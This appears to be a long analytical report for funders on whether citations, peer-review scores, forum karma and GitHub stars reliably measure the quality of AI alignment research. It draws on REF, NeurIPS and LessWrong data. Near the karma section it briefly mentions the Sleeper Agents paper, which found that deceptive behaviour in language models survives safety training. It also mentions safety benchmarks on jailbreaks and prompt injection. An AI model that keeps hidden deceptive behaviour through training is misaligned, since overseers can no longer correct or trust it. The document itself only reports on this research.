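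Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) used the same assessment in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* and found that raw counts tracked the scores better than field-normalised ones in more than two thirds of subjects, including computer science. They compared articles within one subject and year, which left little for normalisation to correct. They also suspect that normalisation added errors, because the Scopus database assigns papers to fields by journal rather than by topic.

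In an earlier test for *The Metric Tide* (2015), statisticians at HEFCE, England's university funding body, compared expert scores from the 2014 round with 15 indicators, including citations, downloads and tweets. The test covered 149,670 pieces of work, 78% of the total. For articles from 2008, which had had the most time to collect citations, the correlation with expert scores was about 0.2 for raw citations and 0.3 for field-normalised ones. Correlations were much higher in some subjects, reaching about 0.7 in clinical medicine.

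HEFCE also used each indicator to predict which papers had received four stars. Even in the best case, one in four of the papers predicted to have four stars had a lower score. Most indicators did worse on recent papers, which is a serious problem for judging alignment researchers, because many of them have published only in the past two or three years.

Some of these mismatches also come from errors by the experts. Co-authors sometimes submitted the same article to different panels, which allows a rough check on the scores. According to *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), two panels gave the same article the same number of stars 58.9% of the time. If panels had assigned stars at random in the overall proportions, they would have agreed about 38% of the time.

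Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since an economics panel and a medical panel can value different things. Within a single panel, agreement on duplicates was 98.9%, but probably only because panels checked for duplicates and gave them matching scores. The best guess for agreement without such checks was 86.4%, based on 44 archaeology articles, but *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* calls this a weak estimate.

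### Why departments give higher correlations than papers

Older British studies reported much higher correlations, often around 0.7 and sometimes 0.9, because they compared departments instead of individual papers. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes a study of music departments in which assessment scores correlated at 0.81 with departments' average citations but only 0.46 with individuals' citation counts.

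Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, explain that errors partly cancel out when we average over many papers. One paper gets more citations than it deserves and another gets fewer, and the department's average is closer to the truth than either. Suppose that true quality has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, of which *B* is between departments and *W* is between papers in the same department. Citations add noise with variance *C* and expert ratings add noise with variance *R*. For averages of *n* papers, the correlation between citations and ratings is

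$$r_n=\frac{B+\frac{W}{n}}{\sqrt{\left(B+\frac{W+C}{n}\right)\left(B+\frac{W+R}{n}\right)}}.$$

Take *B* = 0.2 and *W* = 0.8, and keep the correlations with true quality from our earlier example, 0.4 for a single paper's citations and 0.7 for its ratings:

| Papers averaged | Correlation between citations and ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.87 |

Each paper's citations are as noisy in the last row as in the first. A funder could therefore use average citations to compare large groups and still make many mistakes when choosing between two applicants. Averaging also won't correct a bias that all of a group's papers share, such as extra citations for a fashionable topic.

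For the 2014 assessment, Traag and Waltman compared the share of each department's work that experts gave four stars with the share among the 10% most cited in its field and year. The Pearson correlation was above 0.8 in five subjects, and 0.86 in physics. For half of the physics departments, replacing the experts with citations would have changed the four-star share by less than three percentage points.

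To judge whether the difference between experts and citations was large, Traag and Waltman simulated different experts repeating the assessment. In physics, the two sets of expert results would have differed almost as much as expert results differed from citations. The simulation is only a rough guide, because nobody knew how much REF experts really disagreed. Traag and Waltman therefore tried one low and one high level of disagreement.

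Some gaps between the panel's ratings and citations were too large to be chance. The physics panel rated Oxford higher than its citations would suggest and St Andrews lower. The panel may have noticed strengths that citations don't reflect, or Oxford's name may have impressed it, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Correlations between totals are even higher than those between averages, but much less informative. A large department has more citations and more four-star papers than a small one, even if its work is no better. Traag and Waltman multiplied two unrelated sets of random numbers by the same department sizes, and the results had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. In mathematics, the correlation between expert ratings and citations was 0.39 for shares and 0.96 for totals. A fellowship's total citation count likewise depends partly on the fellowship's size.

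### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, and it publishes a lot of alignment research. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how consistent its reviewing was. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

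| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Second committee accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Second committee rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or about a quarter. Most of the papers they agreed on were rejections. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about three quarters if both had picked papers at random.

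To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i*, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores was subjective after correcting for harshness.

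This estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. If it is right, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, because averaging reduces the effect of personal opinion. The actual correlation was 0.55.

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which appeared in other good conferences and journals. The correlation for these was 0.22. The most cited of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

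Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. This is plausible, but leaving out the low scorers also weakens a correlation, as with MATS's coding test.

Reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and these judgements had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier for others to use and cite.

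NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. About half of the accepted papers would again have been different with new reviewers, and the committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. Reviewing was not noticeably more or less consistent than in the earlier experiment.

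The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A NeurIPS spotlight is therefore weak evidence that an applicant's paper was better than the others at the conference.

Some of the disagreement between experts must come from different ideas of what makes a paper good, not just from careless reviewing. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank the papers they had submitted. When two co-authors ranked the same papers, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, although both presumably knew the work well.

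Review scores seem to agree much better with citations at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a Spearman correlation of 0.57 between average review scores and citations over 17 months. The correlation was 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones.

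But their sample was small and unusual. They deliberately picked similar numbers of papers from most of the score range, so it contained far more very good and very bad papers than a normal pool. The citation analysis covered only 126 papers that had at least one citation. An earlier analysis of ICLR 2020 that they mention found correlations of only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers.

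Good review scores can also lead to citations, because they get a paper into the conference, where more people see it. This publicity may explain some of the correlation in a sample that mixes accepted and rejected papers. Correlations within the accepted group or within the rejected group are better evidence that reviewers and citing authors value the same things.

### How noisy ratings lower the correlation

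If expert ratings are inconsistent, even a perfect measure of quality can't correlate very strongly with them. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of citations}}.$$

Reliability is the correlation we would get between two independent measurements of the same papers, such as the average scores of two committees. Even if citations were perfectly reliable and matched the experts' shared view exactly, their observed correlation with expert ratings could be no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability.

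| Ratings | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One ICLR 2025 reviewer | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Average of about four ICLR 2025 reviewers | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| NeurIPS 2014 committee | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| NeurIPS 2021 committee | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If the true correlation between citations and quality is 0.5 and one ICLR reviewer rates each paper, we should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.29. Someone who overlooked the reviewers' inconsistency would wrongly attribute the entire shortfall from a perfect correlation to citations.

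We can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the 0.22 for rejected NeurIPS papers by 0.74 to get 0.30. This correction is crude because reliability depends on which papers are in the sample. Reviewers agree more easily when comparing an excellent paper with a terrible one than when comparing two decent papers. In Huang and Zhou's specially chosen sample, the cap was 0.95 instead of 0.81, so noisy reviews had little effect on their 0.57.

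Among accepted NeurIPS papers, the reliability of the review scores was probably well below 0.55. If it was only 0.2, noise capped the scores' correlation with citations at 0.45, and the observed correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.11. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. So the result doesn't show that citations are useless for comparing good papers, but noisy reviewing alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation.

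More importantly, the correction estimates how well citations would match the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers, which may not be accurate. Errors that reviewers share with citing authors, such as a bias towards famous laboratories, would still inflate the correlation. HEFCE found that in a few subjects, men and established researchers got higher scores than women and early-career researchers whose work had similar metrics, which may indicate bias in the ratings.

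### Adding AI reviewers

Huang and Zhou had three language models rate ICLR papers using five methods, and compared the ratings with human scores and citations. In their main tests, the models read only the title and abstract. On the 126 papers with citation data, the best method had a correlation of 0.38 with citations, compared with 0.57 for the human scores. Most of the AI ratings added little information about citations beyond the human scores.

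The exception was a method in which the model scored five papers together. Its ratings still correlated with citations at 0.30 after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores. The ratings may reflect something about a paper's likely influence that the reviewers missed, although the correlation could also be due to chance in a small sample.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the judgements of biomedical researchers who recommend papers on a website after publication. The models had to separate 4,994 papers with at least three recommendations from 4,538 papers in the same journal issues with none. The best model, which had been trained on examples, was right more than 80% of the time. But the models were right less than half the time at predicting whether an expert had called a paper good, very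 good or exceptional, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

The models' ratings also agreed better with citations on the first task (coefficients of up to 0.63) than on the second (up to 0.45), though these are different kinds of coefficient and can only be compared roughly. Like conference reviewers, the models were better at coarse distinctions than at fine ones.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so their results are a poor guide to what a funder could get from an AI reviewer today. Huang and Zhou mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the most advanced model that Wu and colleagues tested was GPT-5. The results do show that agreement with experts and agreement with citations are separate tests, since Huang and Zhou's five methods ranked differently depending on whether they were compared with review scores, citations or acceptance decisions.

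### What is different about alignment research

No published study appears to compare citations with alignment experts' ratings of the same work. Evidence from mathematics and machine learning suggests a positive but modest correlation for individual papers. Three features of alignment research could make the correlation weaker or harder to interpret.

The first problem is that citation databases miss some work, though OpenAlex, an open database of research, has very good coverage by ordinary academic standards. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found that it contains everything in Scopus and more, and that the two databases rank countries very similarly.

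OpenAlex's coverage of AI companies is much worse. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers there, because OpenAlex leaves out work that companies publish on their own websites. They had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from those sites and fill in missing citation counts from other sources.

With this work included, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six American universities in the study. Anyone who used OpenAlex alone would have concluded that Anthropic had none. These totals don't show that the companies' papers are better, since people may cite them because the companies are famous or their models are widely used.

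The gaps also lower the citation counts of papers that a database does include, because it usually won't record citations from forum posts or company articles. HEFCE found that work with and without metrics data had different chances of getting four stars, even in subjects with good coverage. We therefore can't assume that missing alignment research is of average quality, or treat a missing count as zero.

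Second, many people who cite alignment papers have aims other than safety. Alignment researchers helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, which companies then used to make their products more helpful. A citation from someone building a better chatbot is weak evidence of the work's contribution to safety.

Expert ratings, like citations, may not measure the quality of alignment research if the experts were judging something else. REF panels scored originality, significance and rigour, and NeurIPS reviewers judged whether a paper was good machine learning research. Even if their scores had a correlation of 0.9 with citations, a funder still wouldn't know whether either one measures how much a paper reduces the risks from AI.

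The third is that researchers who work on alignment, broadly defined, belong to separate communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that 83.1% of collaborations in its sample were within either the safety or the ethics community, and that about 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. These figures measure co-authorship, not citations, but people are more likely to know and cite the work of their own community.

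If communities differ in size and citation habits, combining them can hide a strong relationship. Here are four invented papers:

| Paper | Community | Expert rating | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alignment theory | 6 | 5 |
| B | Alignment theory | 8 | 15 |
| C | Language models | 5 | 100 |
| D | Language models | 7 | 200 |

In each community, the paper with the higher rating has more citations, so Kendall's coefficient is 1. Across all four papers, the more cited paper has the higher rating in three of the six pairs and the lower rating in the other three, so the coefficient is 0. A funder who ranked the papers by citations would put paper B third, although the experts rated it highest.

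A direct test in alignment research would be affordable. Researchers could ask experts to rate 100 papers and posts from several communities separately for soundness, usefulness and contribution to safety, without seeing citation counts or karma. If alignment experts are about as consistent as ICLR reviewers, four ratings per work would put the cap at 0.81, and ten would raise it to 0.91. At the roughly $300 per review that the ODYSSEY trial paid, four ratings per work would cost about $120,000 and ten about $300,000.

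## How well karma predicts later and more careful judgement

Forum posts have no equivalent of the REF, so most tests of karma compare it with a later vote by users of the same forum. LessWrong's vote is the Annual Review, and the EA Forum held a similar one, the Decade Review, on writing from the first decade of effective altruism. These votes are slower and more careful than ordinary upvotes, but the voters aren't independent experts.

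### LessWrong's reviews

After the first Annual Review, which covered about 75 posts from 2018, a LessWrong user found a Pearson correlation of 0.355 between karma and review votes, or 0.425 without one post that people had voted down because of its author. Another user thought the relationship looked decent up to about 150 karma and much looser above that. They suspected that popular posts attract upvotes just because they are popular. A change in the voting system could also be responsible, since users couldn't choose between normal and strong votes until June 2018.

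Of the 50 LessWrong posts from 2023 with the most karma, 26 also finished in the top 50 of the ranking in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Only 0.8% of all posts from that year did, so posts with very high karma were much more likely to finish there. Ten of the 50 finished lower, and the other 14 weren't ranked. Nobody could vote for those 14 in the final round because they had no reviews.

Among the 36 posts on both lists, the exact karma score was a much weaker predictor of review position, with a Spearman correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.05 for the 16 posts about AI and 0.52 for the other 20. With so few posts, the true correlation for AI posts could easily be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5, and the difference between the two groups may be chance. All 36 posts also came from the top 1% by karma, and a narrow range weakens correlations, as it did among accepted NeurIPS papers.

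Here are some of the posts on alignment research:

| Post | Karma | Place in the review |
|---|---|---|
| SolidGoldMagikarp (strings that make language models behave oddly) | 675 | 19 |
| The Waluigi Effect (why a chatbot might turn into its opposite) | 643 | No review |
| Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector | 441 | 18 |
| Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network | 335 | No review |
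| Model Organisms of Misalignment | 329 | 16 |
| Towards Monosemanticity | 289 | 74 |
| AI Control | 281 or less | 1 |

The karma scores are from June 2026, so they include votes from people who may have found a post through the review. Even so, the winner, a post on AI control, wasn't among the 50 posts with the most karma. Karma didn't predict review rank any more precisely among lower-scoring posts. A post on rationality training had 205 karma and came 21st in the review, while one on whether we can learn anything about AI training from evolution had 206 and came 127th.

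The results for 2024 were similar. At least 19 of LessWrong's 50 highest-karma posts match the descriptions of the review's winners. In *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, Screwtape counted 364 posts from that year with at least 100 karma. Of the 314 outside the top 50, at most 31 won. The chance of winning was therefore at least 38% for the top 50, at most 10% for the other posts with at least 100 karma, and below 1% for posts with less.

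Screwtape also predicted that popular fundraisers, obituaries, April Fools' jokes and project announcements would do badly. People upvote these to show support or sympathy, or because they laughed, and don't expect to reread them. The 2024 post with the most karma, a fundraiser for LessWrong, never got a review.

Voters in the review also ranked some lower-karma posts highly. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. Only two of the six were among the 50 posts with the most karma. Voters may have recognised that the other four were underrated, or they may have voted for the whole series because they liked some of it.

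### The EA Forum's Decade Review

In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the top 150 entries in the Decade Review with a list of the 371 posts with the highest inflation-adjusted karma. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47. More than half of the review's entries weren't on the karma list, and Young gave them all a karma rank of 1,000.

The coefficient is cruder than it looks because it doesn't distinguish a post that just missed the karma list from one that hardly anyone upvoted. Young also started from entries that had done well in the review, so the comparison leaves out popular posts that did badly. He gave karma a passing grade, but for someone who wants to find the best posts, missing more than half of them seems a more serious problem than the coefficient of 0.47 suggests.

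Another EA Forum user compared karma with estimates of how much good posts had done. Sempere (2021) made those estimates in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* and warned that they were uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The correlation was 0.4 across the eight posts with usable data, but with so few posts the true value could be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.9. All the posts had won prizes, so the comparison also can't show whether karma separates good posts from bad ones.

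The user tried to convert karma into impact, but the results were implausible. A good blog post and an excellent one differed by less than 4 points, and a particularly valuable paper was worth only 475, when the user thought it should be more like 10,000. Even if karma ranks posts in roughly the right order, a post with twice as much karma may be no more valuable, or far more than twice as valuable.

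In 2023, the EA Forum asked users to mark the posts they had found most valuable. Staff then looked for posts with many marks but little karma, and six of the ten most underrated were about AI. This fits the idea that karma undervalues specialised work, but some posts on the list had only three marks. The forum first showed users the posts they had upvoted and then sorted by karma, which probably made the marks agree more closely with karma.

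### Why these tests are weak

The same people influence both a post's karma and its score in the later review. In the review of 2022 posts, users with at least 1,000 karma were 36% of the voters and cast 56% of the votes, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The site then gave their votes three times the weight of other people's. Their ordinary karma votes also count for more, so if they share a mistaken view about alignment, it will raise or lower both scores.

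Popular posts stay on the homepage longer, so more people remember them when nominations open a year later. An excellent post that only 20 people saw may not get the two positive votes it needs. The winners may therefore have high karma partly because only posts that enough people had read could win.

Most comparisons of karma with later judgement leave out the thousands of ordinary posts. Including them would probably raise the correlation, but mostly because karma separates obviously weak posts from decent ones.

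The review isn't a reliable standard for technical research. The top-ranked 2022 post was an essay listing reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and the highest-ranked post on interpretability experiments came 31st. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper about how neural networks store more concepts than they have neurons, came 73rd. Its successor, *Towards Monosemanticity*, came 74th the following year. The post for *Towards Monosemanticity* was a two-minute summary linking to the full paper, so people may have been voting on the summary or may never have opened the paper.

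When karma and the review disagree about a technical post, we can't assume that the review is right. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper showing that deceptive behaviour in language models can survive safety training, had 310 karma but no review. In a comment on *2019 review voting results*, one reader was surprised by the low ranking of a post they considered one of the five most important for AI safety in five years.

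### Do early votes snowball?

If people upvote a post because others already have, some of its karma comes from the luck of the first few votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias*, using a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they took 101,281 comments and randomly raised, lowered or left alone each one's initial rating.

When researchers gave a comment an artificial upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted some more downvotes, but other users' corrective upvotes cancelled these out overall. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the artificial ratings drew more people into voting and changed how they voted. The team found little evidence that an upvote attracted people who were more inclined to be positive.

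A 25% change matters a lot among posts with similar scores. The 50th post on the 2023 karma list had 281 points, and 25% more would have put it level with the post in 21st place. But luck of this size can't explain why one post has 300 points and another has 15.

Alignment posts may also be less vulnerable than these averages suggest. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that positive votes led to more positive votes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or information technology. Technical alignment posts seem closest to information technology, while posts about AI policy or the behaviour of AI companies resemble politics.

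In a small 2012 experiment on LessWrong, described in *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern used a second account to comment on new posts by Gwern and a few other volunteers. A coin flip decided whether the comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account didn't actually vote on the posts, and Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

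| Comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoted | 8 | 44 | 35.5 |
| Downvoted | 9 | 21 | 19 |

The first mean drops to 33 without one very popular post. If the comments had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, or 20% with that post excluded. Gwern still considered the result some evidence of an effect, since only a huge effect could have been clear with 17 posts, but didn't take the estimated size very seriously.

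The experiment had no control group of posts without a comment, so it can't show whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. It also tested comments rather than visible votes. The negative comments ended up with about -6 karma on average and the positive ones with roughly zero, so LessWrong users were apparently quicker to punish lazy criticism than lazy praise.

### What gets more karma than it deserves

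Karma's clearest bias is towards topics on which everyone has an opinion. Suppose 600 forum readers can follow a post about how the community should behave, and a quarter of them upvote it, so it gets 150 votes. Only 50 readers can follow a proof, and 80% of them upvote it, so it gets 40. The proof has far less karma, although a much larger share of the readers who could follow it upvoted it.

On the EA Forum, all ten of the highest-karma posts from 2022 were about the community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. Two staff members saw this as a problem, partly because authors may infer that the forum cares more about the community than about the world's problems. Some community posts are valuable, and a good critique of an organisation can affect how people spend a lot of money.

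Adding up votes also hides disagreement. If every vote is worth one point, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. Someone assessing a technical post would want to know whether it divided a large audience or pleased nearly everyone in a small one.

Careful work doesn't necessarily earn more karma either. One LessWrong author spent about a month working full-time on two posts, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The author thought this was normal, because longer projects produce boring technical detail while quick posts contain stories and speculation. They also advised people who want karma to avoid mentioning AI, because the homepage ranking penalizes AI posts by default. If so, an alignment post needs a warmer reception than a post on another subject to reach the same score.

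The same research post can also get a different score depending on which forum the author publishes it on. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* looks at posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. One reader thought LessWrong users were more interested in thinking about individuals and society, and EA Forum users in how organisations work, but could point to only a few examples.

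Newer posts have an advantage in karma because forums grow and voting systems change. Average karma on the EA Forum rose for several years, with a sharp increase around December 2018, when the forum introduced weighted votes without recalculating old ones. One 2015 post had stayed at about 10 karma for most of the time it had been up, then gradually rose to 59 under the new system as people found it through links.

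One correction is to divide a post's karma by the average for the month it appeared. A post with 60 karma scores 4 if the average that month was 15, while a post with 100 karma scores 2.5 if the average was 40. By this measure, the best-received EA Forum post up to March 2021 was from 2014. The correction doesn't account for votes that arrive years later, or for changes in how widely scores vary.

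The number of voters in LessWrong's reviews has also grown, partly because the rules changed. In the review of posts from 2018, voters needed at least 1,000 karma, and 59 people voted. In the review of posts from 2022, 333 people voted, 121 of whom had at least 1,000 karma, so the number of established users voting roughly doubled. Vote totals from different years' reviews therefore can't be compared directly.

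Linking to a post takes more effort than voting on it, and a ranking by pingbacks would favour posts that later authors needed, including some too difficult to be popular. But a link can also be a passing mention. The pages that link to the results of the 2019 review include a podcast episode about why AI systems might seek power and a question about the meaning of LessWrong's logo. Pingbacks share the main weaknesses of citation counts, and older posts have had longer to collect them.

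### Was karma ever meant to grade research?

Defenders of karma reply that votes only record what readers want to see more of, so these complaints fault karma for failing to do something it was never meant to do. One EA Forum user argued that high karma is useful because it identifies posts that are interesting and accessible to a general reader. They thought that most high-karma posts are good, but that many good posts have low karma because they are technical or few people saw them.

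Karma is a reasonable way to choose casual reading, but it is less reliable for funders because a specialist's best work is likely to be among the good posts with low karma. The LessWrong team calls karma "a pretty messy indicator" when explaining why it limits the power of high-karma users in its annual review.

Young accepts that karma measures popularity but thinks a forum could do better at showing people posts they will later be glad they read. He suggests ranking posts by the votes of about 50 respected users, though this would give a small group even more influence. His other suggestion is to rank posts by forecasts of how they will do in a future review, which would reward people for noticing when a popular post is likely to be forgotten.

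*Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced prediction markets on whether LessWrong posts would reach the top 50. When a post reaches 100 karma, a program opens a market with the probability set at 14%, and users can bet play money on the outcome. But Screwtape found many markets where nobody had bet, including some on posts that obviously had little chance. In those cases, the forecast contains no information except that the post reached 100 karma.

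## What GitHub stars and other signs of adoption show

Alignment researchers also produce software, which leaves records of use that forum posts don't. GitHub counts stars and forks, and other sites count downloads and list the projects that depend on a package. Some of these signs imply much more real use than others.

### From a bookmark to a working project

A star count is closer to karma than to a count of users, because people can star a project without running its code. Among developers surveyed for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), who could give more than one reason, 52.5% said they had starred a project because they liked it, 51.1% because they wanted to find it again later, and only 36.7% because they were using it or had used it.

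A fork is a user's own copy of a project. People often fork a project to change its code, so a fork suggests more interest than a star. But like starring, forking doesn't require any work on the code.

A download at least means that a computer fetched the software. PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that the counts are very inaccurate and are weak evidence of a project's quality. Over a year, a researcher who installs a package once and uses it every day may add one download, while a team whose automated tests reinstall it 50 times a day can add about 18,000.

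Dependent projects are usually better evidence, since someone has built software that relies on the package. But a dependent project may have few users of its own, or come from the package's own developers.

Two popular alignment tools illustrate these problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a framework for testing language models, and TransformerLens is a library for studying their internals. In late August 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded 1,281 stars and 286 forks for Inspect. By June 2026, Inspect had 2,170 stars and 550 forks. Pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* reported about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, a count that includes automated traffic.

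That figure doesn't show how many people use Inspect. Teams probably run tests with it automatically on many machines, while an interpretability researcher may install TransformerLens once and keep working with it, so comparing their downloads could be very misleading about which tool has more users. Composite scores don't solve the problem. DepScope's *transformer-lens* gave the library 75 points out of 100 for health in April 2026, but 65 of them were for maintenance, security and maturity, and only 10 for popularity.

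Inspect Evals, a companion package of ready-made tests, had 687 stars and about 456,000 monthly downloads, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. It had about a third as many stars as Inspect but only about an eighth as many downloads, though the two download figures come from different sites, which may count downloads differently.

Dependents, the packages that require a tool, can also be weak evidence of adoption. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-cyber 0.1.0* (2025) requires Inspect, but the same institute develops both. An outside interpretability package requires TransformerLens, but it had only 820 downloads in a month (PyPI Stats, *glassbox-mech-interp*). Installing it usually installs TransformerLens too, so dependents can also raise a tool's own download count.

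The best public evidence of use is research in which someone explains what they did with the tool. TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists such work. The developers have a reason to choose flattering examples, but a funder can read the papers and check whether the tool mattered. Use inside companies is harder to see, and an assessor may have to ask the companies. As with citations, even heavy use doesn't show that a tool improves safety.

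### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied how adoption relates to the quality of research code. They collected 31 papers presenting safety benchmarks for language models and 382 other papers on the same three topics:

- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a model's input override what its user or developer wanted
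- hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

All the papers appeared between November 2022 and November 2024.

Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. If they got different results, the study kept the better result, so the figures are fairly generous.

| Result | Share of the 31 papers | Papers |
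|---|---|---|
| Code ran without changes | 39% | 12 |
| Code ran after changes | 29% | 9 |
| Code didn't run | 10% | 3 |
| No code available | 23% | 7 |

The most common problems were incompatible versions of other software, and scripts that looked for files in folders that didn't exist. Only 16% of the papers came with flawless installation instructions. Even when the code worked, getting it to run took about two hours on average.

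Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citations per day since publication, excluding self-citations. Papers whose code ran unchanged had more citations than papers with no accessible code, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Papers whose code needed changes showed no clear advantage.

This evidence is limited because the study compared only 12 papers with 7, and it found no clear difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs. Working code may attract users, but careful researchers may also write better papers and release better code. Popular benchmarks may also get more bug reports, which help maintainers fix the code.

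Chu and colleagues used automated tools to score the code for style, complexity and ease of maintenance, and found no significant relationship between these scores and either citations or stars. This isn't very surprising, because someone who only wants to run a benchmark has little reason to read its code.

The authors' prominence predicted citations much better. The highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated with the paper's citation count (Spearman 0.73), but not significantly with the quality of its code. Prominent researchers may get more attention because they are already known (cumulative advantage), or they may design more useful benchmarks. Chu and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. Larger teams are also more likely to include someone prominent.

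Stars per day and citations per day had a correlation of 0.47. If both followed bell curves after a suitable transformation, then in about two thirds of pairs of benchmarks, the one with more stars per day would also have more citations per day. The two measures are therefore related, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

Benchmarks also tended to have more stars than the other papers, though not significantly more citations. A funder who ranked research by stars would therefore favour benchmarks. Only 44% of the comparison papers had a public code repository, so the other 214 had no star count.

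Star and citation counts also don't show whether people use a benchmark in the same way. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems related to a major change in the library. The two testers fixed the failures in different ways. Two research groups that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have run slightly different tests.

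The study can't show whether popular benchmarks measure safety well, because well-written code can implement a poor test. The papers also came from four curated lists of safety research, so obscure work is probably missing. Coding agents may have made broken code less of an obstacle since 2024.

### Buying stars

Stars are also easy to fake. Sellers offer them in batches of 50 or 100, some developers trade them, and a few companies have given gifts to people who star their projects. Start-ups have a reason to inflate their star counts because investors look at them, and job applicants can use fake stars to make their profiles more impressive.

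He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. A seller has to deliver stars quickly, either from new throwaway accounts or by using the same accounts again and again. The search therefore looked for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one project and does almost nothing else on GitHub.
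- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same projects, and each project gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about five million of them through the lockstep pattern. But fake accounts sometimes star well-known projects to look normal, so a project with suspicious stars may be innocent. He and colleagues counted a project as having a fake-star campaign only if suspected fakes exceeded 10% of its all-time stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of its new stars. This left 18,617 projects and 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

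To check the method, they applied it to a known malware operation, and it found 81% of the operation's projects. By January 2025, about 90% of all the projects with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that the method finds suspicious projects, but it can't prove that a particular owner bought stars.

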